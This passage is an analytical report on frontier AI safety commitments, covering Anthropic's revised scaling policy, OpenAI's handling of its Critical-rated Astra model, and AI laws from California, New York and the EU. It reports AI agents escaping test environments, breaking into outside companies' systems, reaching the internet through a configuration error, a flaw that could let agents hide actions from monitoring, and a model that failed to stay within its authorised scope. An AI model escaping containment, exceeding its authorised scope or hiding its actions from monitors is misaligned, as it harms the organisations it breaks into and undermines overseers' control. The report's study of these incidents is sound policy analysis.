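In an appendix on competitors, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment, but only for models that meet this high bar for automating research. In the first of two scenarios, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor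 with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither scenario covers a close race in which one competitor is careless. Anthropic writes that this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It is also the situation in which a promise to stop would hurt the company most. In the appendix's third scenario, a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost. In that case, Anthropic promises a significant effort but not necessarily a delay.

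Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 8 July, states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, which indicates an intention but does not oblige it to pause. Anthropic introduced this point in April as a clarification, since version 3.0 did not prevent it from pausing.

Some of the other revisions strengthen outside scrutiny. Since April, the Trust has been able to request an external review and must approve the reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in a public Risk Report. But it also narrowed internal access, and unredacted reports now go to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

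A more technical revision could affect when Anthropic has to delay. In version 3.4, a model reaches the threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If AI tools doubled the pace of research while a chip shortage halved it, overall progress would stay the same and the second test would not be met. Anthropic reasonably argues that the threshold should capture progress that keeps accelerating. But the promises to delay use the same threshold, so they might not apply even when AI is already doing much of the research.

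### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer stops while others continue, the danger to the public may hardly fall, because it depends on what all developers do. Anthropic argues that the danger could even rise, because the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models.

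Anthropic gave two further reasons, both about the limits of acting alone. Its old policy implied that more capable models would need protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic cites the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest level of such security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. The company had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clear, but it found them increasingly focused on competitiveness and growth.

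Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and helped METR develop the idea of such policies in 2023, gives a more candid personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). He writes that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting it so severely that the effect would be similar.

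This gave the company a reason not to declare that a threshold had been reached. Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track. He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure. On this view, a commitment that would hurt a company if triggered can make the company less safe, because it has to assess risks honestly before it can do anything about them.

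On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. It said that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly hard and required more subjective judgment than it would like. The result therefore depended on judgment, which commercial pressure could influence, though the announcement does not show that it did.

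Tests for biological risk were also inconclusive. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, which kept the company from arguing convincingly that the risk was low but did not prove that it was high. A laboratory trial takes so long that more powerful models are available by the time it ends. Karnofsky therefore doubts that pausing at the first sign of danger would persuade anyone. He expects that in today's politics a pause would make Anthropic look alarmist and help its competitors raise money and recruit staff.

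The collective-action argument is strongest when competitors are close behind and indifferent to safety. It is weaker as a reason for Anthropic never to promise a pause, because the company also influences how fast its competitors move. A pause by a leading developer could reduce the pressure on competitors to move quickly or give governments a reason to act. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might be right in some future circumstances, but doubts that anyone could define them well enough in advance. His argument also depends on Anthropic's belief that the world is safer with the company at the frontier, and any developer could make the same claim about itself.

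### What the critics objected to

Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's honesty but argued that it had broken promises people had relied on. He also noted that the old exception depended on a competitor reaching the threshold, whereas version 3.0 allows Anthropic to reach it first, unless the company is so far ahead that the appendix applies.

Oliver Habryka, another critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed that Anthropic should abandon it. He still wanted people to hold the company to account, because otherwise promises would mean nothing. Karnofsky wants readers to judge a revision on its merits, without presuming that loosening a commitment is wrong. But a commitment is useful mainly because others can rely on it when the company would prefer to do something else.

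Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made this point in the same debate, and also argued that Anthropic had used its commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety and to promote voluntary promises when governments were more willing to consider regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the company and many of its staff had presented the commitments as far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and called this poor judgment. But he disputed that this had hurt the prospects for regulation, arguing that the voluntary policies were meant to show lawmakers what worked.

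According to TIME, Chris Painter of METR was concerned that risks described in a series of company reports could grow without any single moment that causes alarm, whereas a fixed threshold can serve as a tripwire.

Williams and Freund changed their minds as they studied the new policy. Their first reaction was "rather negative", because a company that has not promised to pause is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises without publishing anything like its Risk Reports. But they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and if it was going to continue anyway, they preferred that it say so openly rather than keep the promise and then use the exception. They also argued that if the real problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign much harder for regulation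 that would bind everyone.

The fear that other companies will imitate Anthropic is reasonable, although Google had already dropped its own provision five months earlier. Anthropic's example is more influential in one way, because it gave competitors a detailed public argument for doing the same.

### Does the change break the Seoul pledge?

Anthropic does not mention Seoul in the announcement or in version 3.0 or 3.4, and the British government does not appear to have commented on whether the change is compatible with the pledge. The answer therefore depends on the text the companies signed.

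The argument that Anthropic breached the commitments begins with the halting clause, which the company accepted without any condition about competitors. It now declines to make such a promise on its own. Its November 2024 overview also named its capability thresholds as its way of meeting the Seoul pledge, but Version 3.0 removed the duty to pause that had given those thresholds much of their effect.

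Anthropic's defenders can point to the revision clause, which lets a company change its approach if it publishes the change and the reasons. Anthropic did both, far more thoroughly than Google. Some of its reasons are also of the scientific kind the clause covers, especially the finding that tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic has not withdrawn from the Seoul commitments, so it can still be held to the promise it deleted from its own policy.

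That last point is correct for the halting clause, which governs what a company does with a model. Changing a policy neither develops nor deploys one. Someone who promised to repay a loan and now says he will pay only if his neighbours repay theirs has not yet missed a payment, though the lender has good reason to worry. Anthropic would break the clause if it went ahead with a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold. When version 3.0 appeared, Karnofsky thought that Anthropic had not yet gone ahead with any high-risk system.

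The sentence before the halting clause is a bigger problem for Anthropic, because it requires a process that lets the company continue only if it judges the residual risk to be below its threshold. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's leaders may continue despite high risks if they judge that the benefits justify them, as long as they explain their decision and obtain the extra approvals. That process has been in force since February and allows what the Seoul text rules out, so the conflict exists whether or not Anthropic has developed a dangerous model.

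Anthropic could try to resolve it by redefining its threshold to count only the danger its model adds to what competitors have already created, much as Google's framework now allows, but it has not done so. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks "in absolute terms", even if the model adds little to the total.

This leaves the revision clause, which helps Anthropic only if "approaches" is read broadly to include the promise to stop. The narrow reading, which fits the clause's purpose better, covers only changes in how a company keeps its promise, but Anthropic changed whether it would keep the promise if its competitors did not do the same. Its explanation also relies heavily on competition and politics, which are not developments in science.

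On the better reading, Anthropic's framework no longer meets paragraph IV, but the company has not broken the halting clause. A defender who adopts the broad reading can argue that the framework still meets paragraph IV, and the signatories appointed nobody to settle the dispute. If Anthropic ever breaks the clause, its own Risk Report may provide the clearest evidence, because the company has promised to publish its estimate of the remaining risk and its reasons for going ahead.

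### The pauses of summer 2026

Anthropic did stop some of its work a few months later, after its models broke into real computer systems during tests. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations in misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

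In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external cyber evaluations. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by trial and error. These steps fit the sentence about pausing in cases outside the appendix more closely than they fit either scenario in which Anthropic must delay, because both scenarios depend on how its most capable models compare with competitors'.

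The pauses are evidence against the view that Anthropic will slow down only if a rule forces it to. They are a weak substitute for the old promise, because the company stopped only part of its training, did so after the harm had occurred, and decided itself how long to wait. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost. A few weeks without some training environments probably does not meet that condition.

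## OpenAI: a danger threshold reached and training paused

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI concluded that its new model GPT-6 Astra had reached the highest danger level in its safety framework. This is the closest example so far of the Seoul pledge in practice. OpenAI held back some of the work, strengthened its safeguards and began releasing the model less than four weeks after its first public warning. It also paused training twice that year after models escaped the environments built to contain them, and it shelved Astra's successor before release.

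### High and Critical models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated on 15 April 2025, covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. It focuses on severe harm, by which OpenAI means an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI classes a model as High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of such harm, and as Critical if it would create a meaningful risk of a new kind, with no ready precedent.

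In cybersecurity, a High model might automate entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working code to exploit them, all without human help. A model also counts as Critical if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out a new type of attack on a well-protected target.

OpenAI may keep developing a High model if it meets a list of security controls, but may not release the model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A Critical model's safeguards must meet that standard during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model. As of April 2025, OpenAI had written security controls only for High models. For Critical models, it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified the required safeguards and controls. That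 promise is as blunt as the halting clause, but OpenAI can end the halt by specifying these requirements and then judging that it meets them.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls even the High standard "super vague", because its requirement, to sufficiently minimise the risk, would be right at any level of danger. OpenAI lists ways to measure a safeguard, such as how often testers get past a refusal or how quickly staff fix a known weakness. But these are only examples, so the framework sets no pass mark that an outsider could apply.

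A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone they designate, appoints the group's members and chair and makes all final decisions. They may also decide without the group, which OpenAI says cannot "filibuster". The board may reverse a decision, and one of its committees oversees the process. The group is supposed to recommend steps that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and OpenAI's later pauses were mostly partial.

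### The competitor provision

Since April 2025, OpenAI has also been able to adjust its requirements if a competitor develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must then publicly acknowledge the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and share information to support that claim.

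These conditions are tighter than the allowance in Google's framework, but they still conflict with the Seoul text, which has no exception for competitors. The condition about overall risk is easiest to meet when the competitor has been most reckless, because a second badly protected model then adds little to the overall risk. OpenAI could also remain "more protective" than a company with almost no safeguards while doing very little itself.

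The framework also has the Safety Advisory Group consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI did not separately commit to announcing when this consideration changes the group's conclusion.

### From the first warning to release

On the evening of 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests and expert assessments, OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra, which was that it could not rule out that the model was Critical in cybersecurity. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. Other work on Astra continued.

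According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), this may have been the first public example of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. Axios also reported that OpenAI would eventually release Astra, so the company was already planning for release while still finding out how dangerous the model was.

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated Astra Critical, the first model it had put at that level. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because material from that test might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built another from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that OpenAI had classed as High, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it also broke through the defences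 of a well-protected browser and operating system.

In the same post, OpenAI declared that Astra's safeguards minimised the risk of severe harm enough for it to be released. When testers used tricks to get round its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also simulated the conditions of a serious breach that its models had caused in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the public version's safeguards, tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of these tests, while Astra did so in none.

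These are large improvements over Astra's predecessor, but OpenAI ran the tests itself. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, leaving other safeguards, such as programs that screen for misuse, to catch them. Under its framework, OpenAI should set a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard, but it did not publish that level alongside the 91.5% figure, so readers could not tell whether Astra had met it.

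AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported the start of the release on 3 September. OpenAI limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it later to more people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might mistakenly stop other users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity.

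### How the steps compare with the halting clause

The table sets OpenAI's decisions beside the relevant parts of paragraph IV.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's decision | Equivalent under paragraph IV |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Astra may be Critical; work without the new controls must wait | The model may have reached the threshold, so work may continue only where the company judges the residual risk acceptable |
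| 28 August | A large training run for future versions of Astra may restart | The company judges that mitigations keep the risk of development acceptable |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, but its safeguards are sufficient for release | The model has reached the threshold before mitigation, and the company judges the residual risk acceptable |
| 3 September | The release begins, with the strongest cyber functions restricted | Deployment may go ahead, with limited access as one of the mitigations |

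The halting clause never applied. OpenAI found that Astra had reached a threshold the company had set, but it did not conclude that the residual risk would stay too high or that no mitigation would work. Its decisions followed the sentence before the halting clause. Some work on Astra had to wait for better safeguards, and OpenAI decided when those safeguards were ready.

OpenAI's own framework arguably required more. OpenAI had promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard, yet on 7 August it paused only part of the work. It could reasonably answer that it had not yet classed Astra as Critical, and that the controls it announced that day began to set the missing standard. This defence would be stronger if the framework had already included the standard, because outsiders could then have compared Astra's safeguards with requirements written before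 OpenAI had Astra to sell.

OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the update was late. On 18 August 2026, 11 days after the first warning about Astra, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewrite was still in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra under the 2025 definition of Critical.

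OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by late November, although it did publish other guidance. On 29 September it outlined practices for one stage of training, including safety cases, which it called an "aspirational north star". The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* quotes the company as still working on a framework to codify the practices. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, OpenAI described safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. It wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser than the 2025 framework, under which the group assesses every covered release.

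### The training pauses

OpenAI's broader pauses began with the July breach, in which AI agents it was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services. OpenAI says Astra was not involved.

Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it announced this on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), smaller-scale training had already resumed. The largest planned run stayed on hold for another ten days.

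It is unclear how far the framework caused this pause. In the August post, OpenAI said it was slowing down because of both the breach and Astra's possible Critical rating, but on 1 September it described the two-week pause as a response to the breach. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, was rated only High, and the other was an unreleased research model. OpenAI had also not monitored every training and test run that used tools, because it had concentrated on those it considered riskiest.

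Zvi Mowshowitz had raised related objections in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* when the framework came out. He wrote that it applied only to specific, measurable threats, and that OpenAI expected ordinary layers of defence to be enough for High models and probably for Critical ones. The breach supports at least part of this criticism. OpenAI itself concluded in August that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework".

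The next pause followed another escape. A research model in training used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, dates this to 20 September, and Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that the model reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed training on 1 October, though it did not announce this until 23 October.

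Before restarting training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its training systems. They found flaws in almost every service that still offered limited internet access. OpenAI patched the flaws and now trains its frontier models without live internet access. It plans to keep this restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would look like.

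Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed some of OpenAI's internal defences in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups said on 22 October, three weeks after training resumed, that they had not verified the fixes.

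In November, OpenAI described an internal system that can stop a model's work within 35 seconds of an instruction. The Indian Express headlined its report *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company shelved the model because, in internal tests, it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back, and said it holds models back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

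Unlike the training pauses, this decision reportedly followed a test result rather than a breach. On 1 September, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better at staying within its authorised scope, but later that month the company reportedly shelved the next version over a problem of the same kind. Progress on one model evidently did not carry over to its successor, so OpenAI has to test each one afresh.

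Holding back a release would also satisfy only part of the halting clause, which covers development as well. OpenAI has said it needs more time, which implies that it still expects to fix the model.

| What OpenAI stopped | Reason | Position since then |
|---|---|---|
| Astra work that did not meet the new controls, from 7 August | Possible Critical cyber ability | Many tasks still paused on 18 August; release began on 3 September |
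| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, for two weeks | The July breach and Astra's possible rating | Smaller runs resumed by 18 August and the largest on 28 August; some experiments still on hold on 1 September |
| Training of the most capable models, from late September | A model in training reached the internet | Resumed on 1 October without live internet access |
| Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Failure to stay reliably within its authorised scope in tests | Apparently still withheld on 18 November |

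### Caution, or a reaction to harm?

The stops can be read as evidence that OpenAI does slow down when it is worried. It announced the first restrictions on Astra the morning after its finding, 25 days before it formally classed the model as Critical. It withheld GPT-6.1 Astra although it had planned a release date. OpenAI wrote in August that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. In its August and September announcements about Astra, it never cited a competitor's behaviour as a reason to lower its requirements, although its framework would have allowed that argument.

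A less flattering reading is that OpenAI stopped only after harm had been done, and decided alone when to stop and resume. The July breach preceded all of these pauses. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation found evidence that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. OpenAI's technical report on the breach accepted that some early signals, with hindsight, "could have triggered an earlier response".

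OpenAI's judgement about when to resume also has a mixed record. It restarted its large training run on 28 August because it considered its new security requirements met. Twenty-three days later, a model in training got onto the internet. The access was limited and OpenAI contained it, and the incident may have been unrelated to that run. But it shows that the company's defences had a gap when it thought they were good enough to go ahead. Shakeel Hashim had objected to this kind of self-assessment in April, when OpenAI released an earlier model. In *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, he accepted that the model might be perfectly safe but argued that no frontier developer should make that judgement itself.

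The less flattering reading fits the training pauses better, since both followed escapes. It does not fit GPT-6.1 Astra, and it only partly fits the August restrictions on Astra, which OpenAI based on test results but introduced less than a month after the breach. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have been as careful without the breach. The critics are right about who decides in every case. OpenAI's own staff judged the danger and the safeguards and decided when to resume, and in October they went ahead before METR and Redwood had checked the repairs.

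All the completed stops were also short. OpenAI knew what needed fixing and expected to fix it within weeks, so stopping was much easier than giving up a valuable model with no prospect of a safeguard. The halting clause exists for that harder case, and nothing OpenAI did in 2026 shows how it would act then. GPT-6.1 Astra may become a better test if the problem is hard to fix and a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime.

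## Whether anyone can make a company stop

Nobody can use the Seoul commitments to force a company to stop, fine it for breaking its promise or order it to withdraw a model. AGORA's copy of the text describes the commitments as voluntary and provides for no monitoring body, penalty or complaint procedure. Consumer law might offer another route, since some regulators can act against companies that mislead the public. But they would have to show that the company had deceived people, not that its model was too dangerous to release.

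The British government gave no sign in 2024 that binding rules would soon replace the pledge. When Computer Weekly asked about mandatory commitments, the spokesperson who said the agreements "speak for themselves" pointed to a planned international network of publicly backed safety institutes. These institutes can test models, but the British one has no legal power to block a release. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

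The later summits did not take up enforcement either. In Paris in February 2025, participating governments issued a statement that only noted the voluntary commitments made at Bletchley and Seoul, and neither Britain nor the United States signed it. At the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, companies announced new voluntary commitments on sharing data about how people use AI and on testing models in more languages. Neither summit produced an official review of the Seoul commitments, leaving outside groups such as the Midas Project to check whether companies kept them.

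### California's attempt to require an off-switch

California's legislature came much closer to requiring a kill switch in the ordinary sense. In late August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, it passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have made developers build a way to shut their models down. The bill covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, along with expensive modifications of such models.

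The bill defined a "full shutdown" as "the cessation of operation" of a covered model's training, the model itself and its derivatives, which included unmodified copies as well as modified versions. Finished models and derivatives were covered only if the developer controlled them. Meta could therefore have complied without recalling copies of an open model that other people had downloaded.

The California bill required developers to have a way to shut down a model before they began training it. They also had to write down when they would use it and consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rent out large computing clusters had to be able to cut off a customer using enough computing power to train a covered model. TelecomLive's *Anthropic says California AI bill’s benefits likely outweigh costs* called the developers' duty "effectively a kill switch".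 The phrase describes this bill better than it describes the Seoul pledge, because the bill required a working means of turning off a running model.

The provisions on when a company had to hold back mattered more than the off-switch, because a company can have an off-switch and never use it. A developer could not release a covered model, or use it for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance, if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The ban filled a gap that Zach Stein-Perlman had noticed in the Seoul text, because it covered a company's own use of a model. It restricted development less than the halting clause did, since a developer that took reasonable care could keep training a model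 that was too dangerous to use.

The state's attorney general could have sued over a violation and asked for an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. If the violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the developer also risked a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used for training, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $200 million of computing power, the maximum fines would have been $20 million and then $60 million. The injunction was the stronger threat, because a company expecting to earn billions from a model might accept such a fine.

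### What the Seoul signatories said about the bill

In his office's announcement of the bill's passage, Senator Scott Wiener said it "codifies commitments" the largest AI companies had already made voluntarily. This is true of safety frameworks and roughly true of the promise not to release a dangerous model. But no company had agreed in Seoul to build an off-switch, pay for an annual independent audit or let a court decide whether it had to stop.

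In a letter to Wiener opposing the bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that dangers such as biological weapons were a matter of national security, best left to federal agencies with the relevant expertise, and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI did not mention the shutdown requirement. It cited the Seoul Declaration, the agreement between governments, among the Biden administration's existing efforts on AI safety, but did not mention the pledge it had signed at the same summit.

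Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised a single provision, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. That is slightly unfair, because OpenAI objected in its letter to giving enforcement to the state's attorney general and a new state board. But OpenAI gave no reason to think a shutdown capability was unworkable.

Google and Meta also sent Wiener letters of concern, according to ThePrint. In a letter written before the final amendments and quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Meta argued that the bill would jeopardise open-source models and relied on standards that did not exist. The complaint about standards was strong, because a judge would have had to decide whether a risk was "unreasonable" when experts had not agreed how to measure it. Open models were also a real difficulty. The shutdown duty did not cover downloaded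 copies, but the ban on dangerous releases required a developer to consider what other people might do with modified versions. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, publicly supported the bill.

Anthropic (2024) took a middle position. After the legislature adopted many of Anthropic's proposed amendments, the company told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". It particularly liked the requirement that companies publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, since nothing at the time stopped them from making misleading statements about their own tests.

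One of Anthropic's remaining concerns was that the attorney general could still seek an injunction before any harm had occurred. It acknowledged that the amendments had substantially narrowed this kind of enforcement, but called the power "a vector for overreach". It argued that the science was too young for officials to prescribe the right precautions, though it thought more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years. The concern is understandable, but a government that can act only after a disaster cannot enforce the halting clause, which is meant to apply before one.

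Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) mentioned the ability to turn models off in its short summary of the bill, but Newsom did not discuss it in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether a model was being used in a high-risk setting.

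The point about small models is a reason to cover more of them, but not a reason to let the largest go without an off-switch. Newsom argued more broadly that rules should follow evidence about actual risks, and he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Scott Wiener's office, called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

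### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, exactly a year after the veto. Wiener's office again described the bill as codifying voluntary commitments, this time more accurately. SB 53 requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. It does not require an off-switch or forbid the release of a dangerous model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

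SB 53 can still support a stop indirectly. If a company's framework promises to halt under certain conditions, that promise is arguably legally binding, because the law requires the company to follow its framework. But the company writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Because SB 53 penalises broken promises, it also gives companies a reason to promise less. Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, though it did not give the law as its reason.

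In an early dispute over a framework's wording, the Midas Project alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required at the High level for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that those safeguards applied only if a model could also work autonomously for long periods. A court could settle what OpenAI had promised without deciding whether the model was safe to release.

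New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's SB 53, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York considered prohibiting the release of dangerous models but ended up requiring developers to publish and follow a framework.

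The European Union went further with its AI Act, which obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to the public or the economy. Companies can show how they comply by signing the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). Signatories of its safety chapter recognise that they must keep checking whether their safeguards work. They also agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict or recall it as necessary. This is close to paragraph IV of the Seoul text, and the company again makes the first judgement. Meta declined to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

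Under EU law, by contrast, a regulator can overrule the company. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require its provider to add safeguards or to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power covers only the European market, so the Commission could keep a model from European customers but could not order an American company to stop training it or selling it elsewhere.

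### The White House accord

The newest American agreement is also voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, all of which had signed the Seoul commitments. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump planned to appoint someone to oversee it. According to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

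The external auditor is an improvement on the Seoul commitments, under which companies could comply by explaining that no outsiders were involved. An auditor can report that a company has ignored its own rules, but under a voluntary accord the company decides what to do about the report.

| Agreement or law | Status | Can anyone outside the company require a stop? | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
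| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | No | None |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, a court could have blocked a dangerous release | 30% of the cost of training computation, for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Commission can enforce it since August 2026 | Yes, the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Only if the company's own framework promises one | $1 million per violation |
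| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Only if the company's own framework promises one | $3 million, for repeat violations |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | None |

### Checking from outside

A rule that companies must follow their own frameworks is of little use if nobody outside can check whether they do. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies hire independent reviewers to check. The reviewer might be a Big Four accounting firm, a specialist such as METR, or both, since accountants know how to audit an organisation and specialists know how to test a model.

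The reviewers could turn each promise in a framework into a specific check. Suppose a company promises to stop training a model above a certain threshold until it has better security. A reviewer could look up when the test results came in and who saw them, then examine computing records to see whether training stopped. Homewood and colleagues set out three levels of ambition for these reviews.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
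|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems |
| Publication | Only the fact that a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company is not complying | No delay | Delay certain actions until a few key areas comply | Delay certain actions until key areas comply |
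| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

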